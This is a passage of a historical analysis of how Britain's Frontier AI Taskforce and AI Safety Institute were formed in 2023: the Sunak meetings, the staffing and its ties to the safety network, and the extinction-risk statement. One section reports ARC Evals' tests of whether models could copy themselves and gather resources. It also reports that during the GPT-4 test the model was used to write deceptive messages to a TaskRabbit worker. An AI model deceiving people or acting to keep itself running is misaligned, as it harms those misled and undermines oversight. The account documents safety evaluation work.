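| Matt Clifford | Designer of the Taskforce | No known post in it. Hassabis had invested in his firm |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Co-founded a company that employed some of its researchers |
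| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | A member, having researched AI safety before founding Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Had employed safety researchers for years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Scientist | None known. His public warnings began in 2023 |

De Zoete and Clifford came from a different elite group. De Zoete had worked with Dominic Cummings at the Department for Education and on the Brexit campaign. Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, wanted scientists and technologists in Downing Street, and wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day there in 2019. He had also championed the agency that Clifford later chaired. Clifford's other contacts were in venture capital. *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025) describes how the American investor Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, offered Clifford a preview of something "cool" in summer 2022, months before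 ChatGPT's public release. Another TIME article describes Clifford as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies.

These men could easily have taken AI seriously without meeting anybody from an Oxford research institute, and that favours the view that other causes explain the government's turn. But they may also have picked up the network's ideas by reading. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford recalled a visit to Beijing where people's list of AI risks closely resembled one from an effective altruism forum, so he evidently knew what such lists looked like. He added that he did not know how far the forum's discussions had caused the resemblance. It is also uncertain how far they influenced his own thinking.

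An adviser with good contacts had unusual freedom to act in 2023. Dunn describes a new science department whose officials had gone months without an office or email addresses, while several units competed to control AI policy. Nobody had clear authority over it, so direct access to the prime minister mattered more than usual.

### The meeting of 24 May

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Sunak together in the Cabinet Room. Two accounts of the conversation disagree about who wanted to discuss the danger.

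Sunak gave his version in 2026 on *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the visitors came to tell him that their technology was improving so fast that it surprised even them, and that it would bring new risks that political leaders had to start thinking about. He said he thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders needed a dedicated forum on AI that included the companies.

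TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the other version, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by asking about the risks, and why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning for November, and got each of them to promise early access to new models.

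In Sunak's account, the company chiefs alarmed him, whereas in TIME's, somebody had already alarmed him before he pressed them. The UK government's official statement from that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says only that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It mentions neither a summit nor model access. The lack of any mention of a summit fits Sunak's memory that he didn't decide to hold one until the following day, although governments often keep unfinished plans out of press releases.

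Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and his version presents AI companies as acting responsibly by coming forward with a warning. TIME's version makes Sunak look shrewd, and its sources are anonymous. Sunak's memory of small details is also shaky. He thought the three chiefs had previously appeared together only at a congressional hearing, but Hassabis attended neither the Senate hearing at which Altman testified that month nor the White House meeting on 4 May.

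Clifford's evidence to MPs in November 2023 gives Sunak's version some support. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford explained the decision to hold a summit by saying that existing systems had surprised their creators and that much larger ones would arrive in 2024. That resembles the first message Sunak remembers hearing from the three chiefs, and Clifford said it less than six months after the meeting. But Clifford talked to the same people and could have heard it elsewhere.

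### A declaration that nobody had published

The declaration in TIME's account must be the extinction-risk statement, because no other well-known text compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The meeting's date is in the official record, so the timing in TIME's account needs explaining.

A witness may have merged two occasions. TIME published its article almost twenty months later, after the statement had become the best-known warning of that spring. Sunak could have asked about it in June, at a later meeting or by phone, and the witness could have remembered the question as part of the famous visit. If so, the statement had no effect on the meeting or on the companies' promise of access, but the following week it could still have strengthened the case for a summit.

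Alternatively, Downing Street may have known about the statement before it was published. The organisers needed time to collect hundreds of signatures, so the three chiefs may have signed, or at least agreed to sign, by 24 May. An adviser could have shown Sunak the text. In that case the network would deserve much more credit, because a statement from one of its organisations would have prompted the prime minister's most pointed question. The statement, which later became the network's most famous public act, would also have begun to affect British policy while it was still private.

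Sunak may also have asked about warnings in general, and a witness may later have linked his question to the wrong document. He probably did not mean the March letter calling for a pause, which none of the three chiefs had signed, but Altman had talked publicly about catastrophic risk for years. If Sunak was asking about warnings of that kind, the chiefs' own words influenced him, and the statement only repeated them.

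A merged memory is the simplest explanation, because it requires only an ordinary mistake. An early sight of the text is also quite possible, and the organisers' records of when each person signed could make it more or less likely. Sunak and the company chiefs discussed existential threats six days before the statement appeared, so its publication cannot have introduced him to the idea. All three explanations are consistent with this.

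### From the meeting to the summit

Two days after seeing the three chiefs, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, at a government office in Darlington. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records a conversation largely about growth and Britain's strengths in technology. The next morning, the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that Sunak already thought the white paper was out of date. It also reported that his own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit on AI. Sunak may have thought of a summit on his own, as he remembers, but others in his party had the idea by that week.

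Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a trip to Washington, eight days after the statement came out. Journalists connected the two. Verdict called his change of position a "hasty reversal" that followed G7 talks and the warning about extinction. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers panicking after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement. If Sunak's recollection is accurate, however, he had decided on a summit five days before the statement appeared and then sought support for it. The statement would have helped him persuade others that the subject deserved a summit.

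The gap of only eight days does not rule out a larger role, because a government may be able to announce a summit in that time and do most of the planning later. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the event for only ten weeks, so much of the detailed work came after the announcement.

Clifford, who had been hired to advise on national capability, was by then also warning publicly about AI's dangers. The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reported that he told a television interviewer people could already use AI to create bioweapon recipes or launch large cyberattacks. Some newspapers presented the interview as a prediction that AI might kill many people within two years, but Clifford said those headlines did not reflect his views.

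Sunak's purpose in Washington was partly diplomatic. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote that Sunak was expected to present Britain as the natural centre of AI regulation, stricter than America and less strict than the EU. Sanchez Graells was sceptical because the white paper's principles were hardly strict at all. Sunak says that Biden supported the summit and promised to send the vice president. A prime minister looking for an international role after Brexit had a good reason to choose AI safety, even if the warnings had persuaded him only a little.

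On 12 June Sunak told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about its dangers, and he announced the companies' promise of access. He may have meant the private meeting, the public statement or both. The next day Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, asked whether the policy had really changed. The tone and the Taskforce's purpose had changed, but the government still proposed no new law.

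*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague 2023) came out on 13 June, after the summit announcement and Sunak's speech, though Tony Blair and William Hague are sometimes included among the people who caused the turn. Their proposals were close to what the government built. They wanted a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, a Taskforce reporting directly to the prime minister, and the abolition of the AI Council. They also warned that badly aligned systems smarter than people might seize control. The government had already said in April that the Taskforce would report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Blair's institute may have made the same case earlier in private, but the published paper is better evidence of how widely the network's worries had spread by June, and of a push to give the new unit more power.

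The same paper criticises recent AI strategies, including the government's, for making "little to no mention" of AGI. The government's 2021 strategy had a page about AGI. If well-connected people in Westminster had forgotten or discounted that page, it probably had little influence on ministers two years later.

### Governments with a thinner network

If the network's local presence mattered, governments with fewer of its members nearby should have responded differently to ChatGPT. France, Canada and Japan had excellent AI researchers but far fewer people working on catastrophic risk than Britain or the United States.

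| Country | Main responses in 2023 | Public institute for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Taskforce, summit | November 2023 |
| Japan | AI strategy council; G7 talks on shared rules for advanced AI | February 2024 |
| Canada | Voluntary code for companies, alongside an AI bill from 2022 | November 2024 |
| France | Money for national AI companies; a committee on generative AI | January 2025 |

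All three governments created something like AISI between three and fifteen months later. ChinaTalk reports that Clifford was surprised by how much of an "outlier" Britain was in building the capacity inside government to deal with AI, though he believed China and the United States had also given the subject much thought.

Access to company chiefs cannot explain the whole difference. Altman met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in April 2023, and President Emmanuel Macron on 23 May, the day before Altman went to Downing Street. Kishida focused on international rules, and in June Macron promised €500 million to create French AI champions. France's plan looks similar to the British Taskforce as it was in April, before its purpose changed. Having famous, worried scientists nearby was not enough either, because Canada was home to both Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and did not quickly create a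 testing body.

These contrasts give the preparation account some support, because Britain had people who could tell an alarmed minister what to build. But Britain was also unusual in other ways, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from the effect of having those people. DeepMind was in London, which Clifford thought mattered a great deal because it gave politicians access to Hassabis. Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley, had £100 million already assigned to foundation models, and could act without waiting for a coalition partner or an EU law. Japan was leading the G7 that year, which gave Kishida an obvious place to put his effort, while Canada already had a bill in Parliament.

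The later institutes are not independent cases either. Officials in Tokyo, Ottawa and Paris had seen Bletchley and could copy AISI, so nobody can tell when they would have acted without the British example. The United States had more of the network's members than any other country, but its institute began at the same time as AISI with about a tenth of the budget, according to TIME. A large network therefore did not guarantee a well-funded public body. With so few countries to compare, the fairest conclusion is that the network may have helped Britain act early, and that a prime minister who wanted to act mattered at least as much.

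### Records that could settle it

Several documents would narrow the disagreement. The Center for AI Safety's records should show when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. The briefing notes for 24 May would show whether officials had prepared Sunak to ask about the risks, who wrote the questions, and whether anybody had seen the statement. A note of Sunak's conversation with staff the next day would help check his claim about the summit, and any earlier drafts of the summit plan would contradict it. Clifford's design papers for the Taskforce from March to June could show when testing for dangerous abilities became central and who suggested it.

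Case and de Zoete could say when their conversation took place and which White House visit it concerned. Sunak's aides could say whether the network's researchers briefed him before the company chiefs did. The preparation account depends most on the claim that they did, which has the least published evidence behind it. Under the usual twenty-year rule, the Cabinet papers from April 2023 should reach the National Archives in the early 2040s.

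## Who staffed the British taskforce and safety institute

The Taskforce's staff are easier to identify than the people who persuaded Sunak, because its chair, Ian Hogarth, published names in three progress reports between September 2023 and February 2024. He also used the reports to advertise jobs, so he emphasized famous recruits and wrote little about junior staff.

### From one researcher to twenty-three

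In June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, was a frontier AI researcher. In the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth identified him as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth then made years of experience his main measure of progress. The team had more than 50 years of combined experience by 7 September and 150 by 30 October, the date of the second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported 168 years and 23 technical researchers in February 2024.

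The team averaged about seven years of experience each, if both figures cover the same people. Large language models were only a few years old, so the total probably includes a good deal of ordinary machine-learning research. One senior professor also adds more years than several young engineers, who might do more of the testing. The totals show that the government hired quickly but are a poor guide to how much testing the team could do.

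Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, and a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* page. When Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, Matt Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for the government's progress on AI. UKTN (2024) reported that Rajkumar had advised DSIT and its predecessor for two years. That would put his start in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Hogarth's date of April 2023 may be when he went full time. If he did start in 2022, officials could consult someone who understood language models before ministers had much reason to ask about them.

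### Counting the network's people

Hogarth named seven advisory board members, three researchers and six partner organisations in September 2023. The number that came from the network depends on the counting rule.

Under a strict rule, a person counts if, before November 2022, an organisation whose main purpose by then was reducing catastrophic AI risk had paid them or funded their work. Grants from Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI also qualify, although Open Philanthropy funded much else.

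Paul Christiano is the only member of the advisory board who clearly qualifies. He had co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems follow human intentions. Clifford does not qualify, and neither do Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; or Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, had no known connection with the subject.

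Bengio is hard to classify. The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, found in its investigation of the Taskforce that Open Philanthropy had given Mila $2.4 million. But Mila is a very large laboratory that had also received about $10 million from Google, and Bengio began warning the public about catastrophe only in 2023. The strict count below therefore excludes him, though he belongs in it if some of Open Philanthropy's money paid for his own research.

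Among the researchers, David Krueger qualifies because the network had funded his Cambridge laboratory. Rajkumar does not qualify, and neither does Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's first research director. Gal is known for his work on Bayesian deep learning, a way of measuring the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* page lists uses of his tools in medicine, in astronomy and at NASA.

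Of the partners, ARC Evals (ARC's testing team), Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety qualify, but RAND, Trail of Bits (a security firm) and the Collective Intelligence Project (which develops ways for the public to help govern technology) do not.

Under a looser rule, indirect ties from before November 2022 also count, such as a grant to a person's institute or to an organisation founded by a partner's head. This adds Bengio and Rajkumar through Mila, and RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money. Under the loosest rule, any grant, job, investment or joint paper counts, whatever its date, if it connects someone to the network or a leading AI company.

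| Named in September 2023 | Strict rule | Indirect ties too | Any tie, any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board (7) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Researchers (3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Partner organisations (6) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total (16) | 5 | 8 | 12 |

Under the loosest rule, Clifford counts because Hassabis invested in his firm. Gal counts because Coefficient Giving awarded him and Lin Li a $371,000 grant, which the University of Oxford announced in *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*. Trail of Bits counts because Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the Taskforce, had once evaluated a model at OpenAI. Only the three national security officials and the doctor do not count.

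A critic of the Taskforce could therefore report that three-quarters of the list came from the network, while a defender could report less than a third. The lower, strict figure is the better measure of what the network supplied, because Coefficient Giving took that name only in 2025 and a grant under that name cannot explain why Gal got a job in 2023. But the strict rule has a serious gap, because it excludes people whose only employers were AI companies, even if they had spent years there working on catastrophic risk.

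It also covers only the people Hogarth named. He wrote that other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The last three belonged to the network, but he did not say how many recruits came from each.

The network's share of the partners fell as the list grew. In October the Taskforce gave contracts to Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty (IT Security Guru, *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, 2023). It then added OpenMined and Apollo Research. Under the strict rule, three of the eleven partners belonged to the network, or four with Apollo, a safety group that opened in 2023. By February 2024 there were more than twenty partners.

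### Five careers

Hogarth had never worked for the network, but he had invested in two companies within it, Anthropic and the London alignment company Conjecture. He founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the investment firm Plural, and he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In a newspaper essay in April 2023, he cited ARC's tests of GPT-4, supported slowing the race to "God-like AI", and called for governments to question company leaders under oath. Ministers made him chair of the taskforce two months later, which suggests that they no longer wanted only an industrial policy.

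Of the five, Christiano had the longest record in the network. He had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team before leaving the company in 2021, and had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

Krueger studied under Bengio at Mila before setting up his laboratory in Cambridge. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, he wrote that he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, "and x-risk in particular". He helped the Taskforce plan its research before the summit, in a role BusinessCloud called consultative. He returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months.

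Jade Leung wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance and then led OpenAI's work on governing AGI. She left in October 2023 to join the Taskforce and became AISI's chief technology officer. Perrigo, a TIME journalist, wrote that she took a big pay cut. The reason Leung gave was that a public body should decide how to govern these systems.

Geoffrey Irving led alignment teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a method in which two AI systems argue so that a person can judge answers too hard to check alone. When Hogarth and Rajkumar started hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit doubted they would ever hire somebody like Irving. They announced his appointment seven months later, and he started in April 2024.

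Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that very few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy at the companies, where safety work could also speed up AI. His reasons came directly from the network's concerns, but the strict rule would exclude him because OpenAI and DeepMind had paid his salary.

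By February 2024 AISI had four senior technical leaders. Leung and Irving had worked on catastrophic risk before ChatGPT's release. Gal and Chris Summerfield came from Oxford laboratories with broader interests. Summerfield, a neuroscientist, had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days.

### Authority and administration

Researchers could design tests, but the Taskforce needed career officials to approve spending, negotiate with the Treasury and open classified files. Ollie Ilott, its director, had managed teams working on Brexit and, early in the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy staff. Hogarth, who admitted that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", compared Ilott to General Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

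DSIT's most senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's money, and the department's ministers answered to Parliament. Downing Street's data science unit provided computing power for the first experiments. The security officials on the advisory board connected the Taskforce with agencies that already studied hackers and weapons. Just before the summit, the government published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information, which no research institute could have released.

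None of this required the network. Sunak could have given Ilott and £100 million to a taskforce on almost any subject.

### How dangerous-capability tests entered government

The network's influence on the tests was clearer. By 2022 developers routinely checked models for bias, false statements and copied text. ARC Evals tested whether a model could keep itself running without human help, for example by earning money, renting computers and running copies of itself. It ran these tests on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. During the GPT-4 test, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. In February 2023 Leung, then at OpenAI, and two others organised a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities.

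Three months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a general method. Testers should first establish whether a model can cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and then whether it is inclined to do so. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause a disaster, assuming somebody misused it or its own goals were bad. Testing should begin during training, so that the developer can pause before the model becomes more capable.

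The 21 authors included Leung, Jess Whittlestone and Markus Anderljung, the three contributors to the AI chapter in *Future Proof* two years earlier. By the end of October, four of the 21 had roles in the Taskforce. Leung was on the staff, Bengio and Christiano sat on the board, and Divya Siddarth was on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. Six of them appear in the AI Safety Institute's plans from early 2024: hacking, help with weapons, persuasion, deception, self-copying and building more capable AI. The institute's approach to evaluations grouped the last four under "autonomous systems". Leung, who had organised the workshop and co-written the paper, was by then in charge of designing the institute's tests. Leung's involvement in all three is much stronger evidence of influence than the resemblance between *Future Proof* and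 the 2021 strategy.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted policymakers to require outside audits of the most capable models and to write the tests into regulation. Britain paid for testing but passed no such law. AISI also studied how AI affected people at work and in private life, whereas their paper set aside risks that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces.

Officials also had sources outside the network for some of these ideas. The UK AI Council had proposed a place to assess models before deployment, and GCHQ had its own expertise in hacking. It is much harder to find an outside source for the tests of whether an AI system could copy itself or build a stronger system.

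### The Citizens' investigation

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens accused the Taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest" involving big technology companies and government. It also made a version of the capture argument, blaming both effective altruists and the companies for the summit's agenda.

- Christiano had worked for OpenAI, which was giving the Taskforce access to its models. He was also advising Open Philanthropy, and sharing a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. ARC, which Karnofsky later advised, was now a government partner.
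- Clifford's firm had raised £130 million from investors who included two DeepMind co-founders, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.
- Bengio's institute had taken Google's money. He also had ties to ServiceNow, a software company that worked for several British public bodies.
- Krueger had received two grants from Open Philanthropy ($1 million and $250,000) and one each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($880,000), the Long-Term Future Fund ($200,000) and the EA Foundation Fund ($10,000).

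Krueger's grants add up to $2.34 million. Open Philanthropy gave its $250,000 to the University of Cambridge for his research over four years. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, its money was for doctoral students and computing at his laboratory. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, the published version of the investigation, misleadingly described about $2.3 million as money he had "personally received". The grants still matter, because a laboratory that depends on a few like-minded funders has reason to keep their goodwill. But Krueger says he was worried about existential risk before he entered the field, so the funders probably chose him for his views.

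The charge about Christiano is more serious because he was advising a body that had made his own organisation a partner. Hogarth announced the appointment and the partnership in the same report, and wrote that every appointment would comply with DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

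The government was far more open about Hogarth. When it appointed him, it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty too, although DSIT considered it outside the Taskforce's scope. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in Stability AI. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He also had to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not share confidential information with his outside businesses.

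The sale cost Hogarth a great deal. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion. He told the newspaper he had a mortgage, "so it wasn't a trivial decision at all".

This is a good answer to the suspicion that Hogarth was using public office to enrich himself. It does not answer The Citizens' question about why the government had not chosen researchers who thought differently, because selling assets does not change a person's beliefs. The Citizens' own selection was narrow, since its case left out the intelligence officials, the doctor and Gal. On 30 October the Taskforce also announced that it had appointed Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI who had led Twitter's team on ethics and accountability. She had left by early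 February, partly to concentrate on other projects. Summerfield took over the work on society, but AISI had lost its best-known critic of present harms after about three months.

Clifford's connections caused trouble again in September 2026, when he resigned as chair of ARIA, the research-funding agency, after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that nobody had alleged he acted improperly. His move shows why critics wanted to know about company ties in 2023, although their concern then was DeepMind.

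### Whether Britain could have hired the same team

Without the network, Britain could still have filled many of the same jobs, though not with these particular people. The civil service had capable managers, and a chair could have come from among the investors Clifford knew. Hundreds of people applied to the Taskforce in its first months. Respected scientists from outside the network, such as Gal and Summerfield, were willing to help, and firms such as Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific already understood hacking and biological threats.

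Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce's hardest problem was persuading senior researchers to join the government, because it could not match what the companies paid. It could offer only a mission, which appealed most to people who already thought AI posed a serious danger. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he learned that AI researchers had been urging colleagues to join and using their goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce. Concern about AI was spreading quickly in 2023, so some talented people would have come anyway, but few of them would have had Leung's or Irving's experience.

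The tests for loss of control depended most on the network. Hogarth had about twenty weeks between his appointment and the summit, and ARC Evals had already tried such tests on two leading models. This supports the preparation account of what the new body tested, but the prime minister's backing and the officials' work explain much better why the body existed. With the same money but no network, Britain would probably have opened the summit with demonstrations of hacking and biological threats, and taken much longer to test whether a model could copy itself.

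## How researchers came to sign the extinction-risk statement

Ian Hogarth, Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving, David Krueger and Yoshua Bengio all worked for or advised the Taskforce or AISI. By the end of May 2023, all five had also signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May with more than 350 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The network wrote the statement and collected the signatures, but it is harder to establish whether it had also changed the signatories' minds.

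### Why it was one sentence

Krueger says the statement was his idea. In *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), an April comment article for New Scientist, he asked why so few experts were speaking up. He opened with the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. He later blamed a taboo, telling Canadian MPs that for most of his time in the field, researchers had feared for their careers if they talked about extinction.

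Dan Hendrycks, who founded and runs the Center for AI Safety, also told The New York Times that many people in AI expressed these worries privately, and that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

If they were right, many researchers needed to know that their peers shared their worry, not to hear a better argument. A professor who privately worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh says nothing, so the colleagues conclude that no serious person is worried. The professor will speak more freely after learning that hundreds of respected people agree, and that everybody else has learned it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. In their preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the organisers wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many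 experts took the worst risks seriously.

A long text would have made this harder, because people who shared the worry disagreed about how a disaster would happen and how to prevent it. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hendrycks also told Fortune that people might object to small details. According to its newsletter, the Center wrote the statement. That is compatible with Krueger having proposed it, but it is unclear whether Krueger or the Center thought of using a single sentence.

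The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed. Starting with Hinton probably made the later requests easier, since few researchers would feel foolish signing alongside him. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They published only the names of people above a certain professional standing, because they thought this would give the list more authority. Although the statement was public, this selection made it more like the endorsements at the front of *Future Proof* than a mass petition.

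### Preparing in 2022

A LessWrong reader asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). One person replied that they had seen "a huge flood of interest" coming in 2022 and had switched from technical work to outreach.

The author was almost certainly Hendrycks. Another participant called them "Dan H", the name of the account that posted *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the statement on the forum. The author also claimed to have written the paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits to Hendrycks. They finished by asking for money for the Center.

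Hendrycks gave two reasons for expecting the change. Language models were improving on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and he thought that above a certain score Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine. Before ChatGPT came out, he had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. In response, he ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk and began a textbook. He finished the natural-selection paper but held it back for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

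Hendrycks wrote this after his forecast had come true, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. But he named several projects whose dates other people could check. His comment shows that the Center had begun outreach before ChatGPT. He did not mention the statement, so we can't conclude that the Center had already planned it. The outreach is still a good example of a specialist preparing for one of Kingdon's policy windows, and it weakens the complaint that nobody in the network had prepared for public attention.

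Open Philanthropy paid for much of this capacity. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, it recommended $5,160,000 for the Center's general costs, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). A second general grant of $4,025,729 followed in April 2023, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), a record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes.

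None of these grants was specifically for the statement, which can't have cost much to publish. They helped the Center employ people who could draft it, approach professors and check hundreds of replies. Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, both signed. The list of signatories gave Karnofsky's position at Open Philanthropy but described Moskovitz only as the head of Asana, his software company, so readers couldn't tell from it that he had helped fund the Center.

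The Center's funding remained insecure despite the statement's success. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it a further $1,866,559 as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of its work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

### Old members, sympathisers and converts

Many of the signatories had belonged to the network for years. Krueger had worried about extinction since 2012, when he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures. Stuart Russell told senators in July 2023 that he had spent a decade on the problem of how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Toby Ord, Jess Whittlestone and Leung had all worked on *Future Proof*. These signatories already agreed with the statement, so their signatures aren't evidence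 that they were persuaded in 2023.

Other signatories had sympathized with the network or taken its money without belonging to it. Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates had been interested in AI safety since 2015, though Gates signed only after the statement's release. Sam Altman, whose company had once received money from Open Philanthropy, had talked about catastrophic risk for years. The network may well have influenced these people, but mostly long before ChatGPT.

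Hinton and Bengio are the best-known converts. Hinton said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak more freely. Bengio told the Senate in July that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but recent systems had persuaded them that it might be only years or decades away.

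Both men were describing the speed of the technology. The network's argument had reached Bengio's laboratory long before he changed his mind. Krueger was already worried when he came to Montreal to study under Bengio, and says he then raised the subject at every opportunity for more than a decade. Bengio very likely heard the argument but began warning the public only in 2023, so the new systems explain the timing of his change of mind much better than Krueger's persistence does.

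They do not fully explain why Bengio and Hinton became worried about extinction. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them and could see the same progress, but he did not sign the statement. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected both men but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. An expert who expected rapid progress also needed a reason to think it would end in disaster. The network had spent two decades developing such reasons, although Hinton and Bengio could have found their own.

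ChatGPT may also get too much credit. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that professors as experienced as he was began telling him in 2021 that they were seriously worried about extinction, and that more did so in 2022. They wanted his advice on what to do. He links their alarm to the growing abilities of large language models, which specialists could observe before the public had a chatbot. Hendrycks's story about the party concerns the same period. Both men have an interest in remembering that others came round to their view, and nobody can check these private conversations. But their accounts agree on the dates even though they describe different circles.

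If they are right, some signatories had changed their minds a year or more before they said so. The network did little to change minds in spring 2023, but it gave people who were already worried a safe way to admit it. Others could have done this, but the organisers knew whom to ask, and some of the professors had already been asking Krueger for advice.

A few signatories came from outside the AI field. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with this danger in time. By September 2023 more than 500 people had signed. No leader of Meta had signed when the statement was released, although a later version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two Meta employees, a research scientist and a marketing director.

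### Comparison with the pause letter

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had organised a longer and more demanding appeal. Its signatories warned of "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds, and asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the May statement "yet another warning", but the two documents had little in common beyond their subject.

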